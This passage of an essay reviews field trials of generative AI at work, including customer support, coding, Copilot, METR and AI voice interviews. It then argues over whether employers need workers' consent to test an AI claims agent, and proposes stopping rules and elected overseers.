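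A review board office had decided that the trial was not research on human subjects. Public Citizen, a US consumer group, complained to the federal government that nobody had asked the trainees or the patients for consent. A trainee could refuse only by leaving her programme. The trial shows that tests of working conditions can produce useful and reassuring results, but nobody knew beforehand that the results would be reassuring.

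### How field trials have treated workers

Economists have run large field trials of AI at work. Their papers explain in detail how companies gave workers access to the AI, but say much less about whether workers agreed to be studied.

*Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, follows 5,172 customer support workers at a large software company. In stages, the company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies during customer chats. With the assistant, workers solved 15% more problems per hour on average. They could ignore its suggestions, but the paper does not describe them agreeing to the study, which relied on the company's records.

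The assistant had learned from earlier chats, especially from what distinguished the best human agents. Newer workers benefited most from it, while the most skilled worked slightly faster but with slightly lower quality. A top agent thus helped teach her less skilled colleagues without extra pay, and would lose money if her bonus depended on outperforming them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ask whether companies should pay workers for such data.

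In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues combined trials with 4,867 software developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed large company. The companies chose at random who got access to a coding assistant, and those developers completed about 26% more tasks. About 30 to 40% of the developers never tried it, so they could evidently decline the tool. But the researchers measured everyone's output, including that of developers without access, and the paper does not describe any way to opt out of being measured.

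*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), by Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, reports on a six-month trial with 7,137 employees at 66 companies. Some of them received Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant for email, meetings and documents. About 80% of those with access used it, and in the second half of the trial they spent around two hours less on email each week. The companies decided to take part. Employees could choose not to use Copilot, but the study included their email and meeting records whether or not they had it.

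Britain's Department for Business and Trade gave about 70% of the 1,000 licences in its late 2024 Copilot trial to volunteers and the rest to staff it chose at random. Keen users can therefore be compared with ordinary ones, which answers the objection that volunteers are unrepresentative, and the department did not have to draft everybody.

Trials that recruit people directly treat them more like medical volunteers. In 2025 the research organisation METR recruited 16 experienced open-source programmers, paid them $150 an hour and decided at random, for each of 246 tasks, whether they could use AI. The programmers could decline to join, and no employer was involved. They took 19% longer with AI, though they believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. The trial used tools from early 2025, which have since improved greatly.

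METR's next trial was harder because programmers were free to withhold tasks. METR reported in February 2026 that 30 to 50% of them were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. The tasks they did submit were probably those where AI helped least, so the results would have understated its benefits. An employer that ordered its staff to submit every task would have had better data.

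Trials of agents that act on their own are newer. Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* (2025) covers about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs, mostly in the Philippines. The recruitment company randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a person, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. Applicants interviewed by the AI received 12% more job offers, and 78% of those given a choice picked the AI.

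The study was what economists call a natural field experiment, in which participants do not know they are part of an experiment. The applicants knew they were talking to an AI, and about 5% of those assigned to it ended the interview because they did not want to talk to it. They were not given a chance to refuse the research. The good results do not settle whether they should have had that choice, though one group could choose their interviewer, which shows that offering a choice was practical.

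In *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), Ju and Aral paired some of 2,310 people with an AI agent and others with a human partner to write advertisements on an online platform. Participants had signed up for the task, so anyone who disliked the agent could leave and lose only the fee. The experiment raises fewer ethical concerns than a company trial, but it provides less evidence of how agents affect people who have to keep working with the same team.

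### Who should control the risk

The best argument for testing without individual consent is that tests protect workers. The programmers in METR's study did not notice that AI was slowing them down, so asking them would not have revealed it. An employer that relied on staff enthusiasm would have given everyone the tool without knowing that it was delaying projects.

Testing an agent can waste far less of workers' time than deploying it untested. Suppose each handler at the insurer has to spend an hour a day correcting the agent's mistakes. A 12-week test on 40 people, with 60 working days, would waste 2,400 hours. If the insurer instead gave the agent to all 400 of its claims handlers and took a year of 220 working days to notice the problem, it would waste 88,000 hours. Even the 40 people in the test would be better off, losing 60 hours each instead of 220.

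This calculation assumes that the insurer would introduce the agent even without a test, since otherwise the 40 handlers would have lost nothing without the test. It also assumes that the insurer will stop if the results are bad. A company that has already announced savings from its agent may instead blame the 2,400 wasted hours on a lack of training and continue.

The argument also supports testing before a rollout, which hardly anyone opposes, more than testing without asking. The insurer could ask all 40 handlers whether they would accept a random draw, then give the agent to half of those who agreed. If 37 agreed, comparing the two halves would still be fair, though the result might not apply to the three who declined. The case for skipping consent is therefore strongest for changes that can't be limited to volunteers, such as the assignment of cases from one inbox, and weaker for the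 log.

Defenders of workers' control reply that people who bear a risk should have a say in its size. The 40 handlers would spend their evenings catching up on claims so that 360 colleagues, and the insurer's shareholders, could avoid the same trouble. The Belmont Report treats the fair distribution of such burdens as a matter of justice. On this view, the insurer should give workers a say in its decisions even if the results are good, just as a landlord should ask before entering a tenant's home even to improve the kitchen.

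Workers with the power to stop a test might end a useful one in its first weeks, when any new system is annoying. Researchers running medical trials deal with a similar problem by agreeing beforehand on the results that would end the trial and giving the interim figures to an independent committee. The insurer could agree with the handlers that the test stops if corrections take more than 45 minutes a day for two weeks running, or if the three who refused receive more than their share of difficult claims. Two handlers elected by the team could see the weekly totals and have the power to suspend the agent when a limit is reached.

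No individual handler could veto the test under such a scheme, and the three objectors might still dislike the agent. But they would no longer have to trust the insurer to notice that the test was hurting them, or to care more about that harm than about getting its 12 weeks of data.
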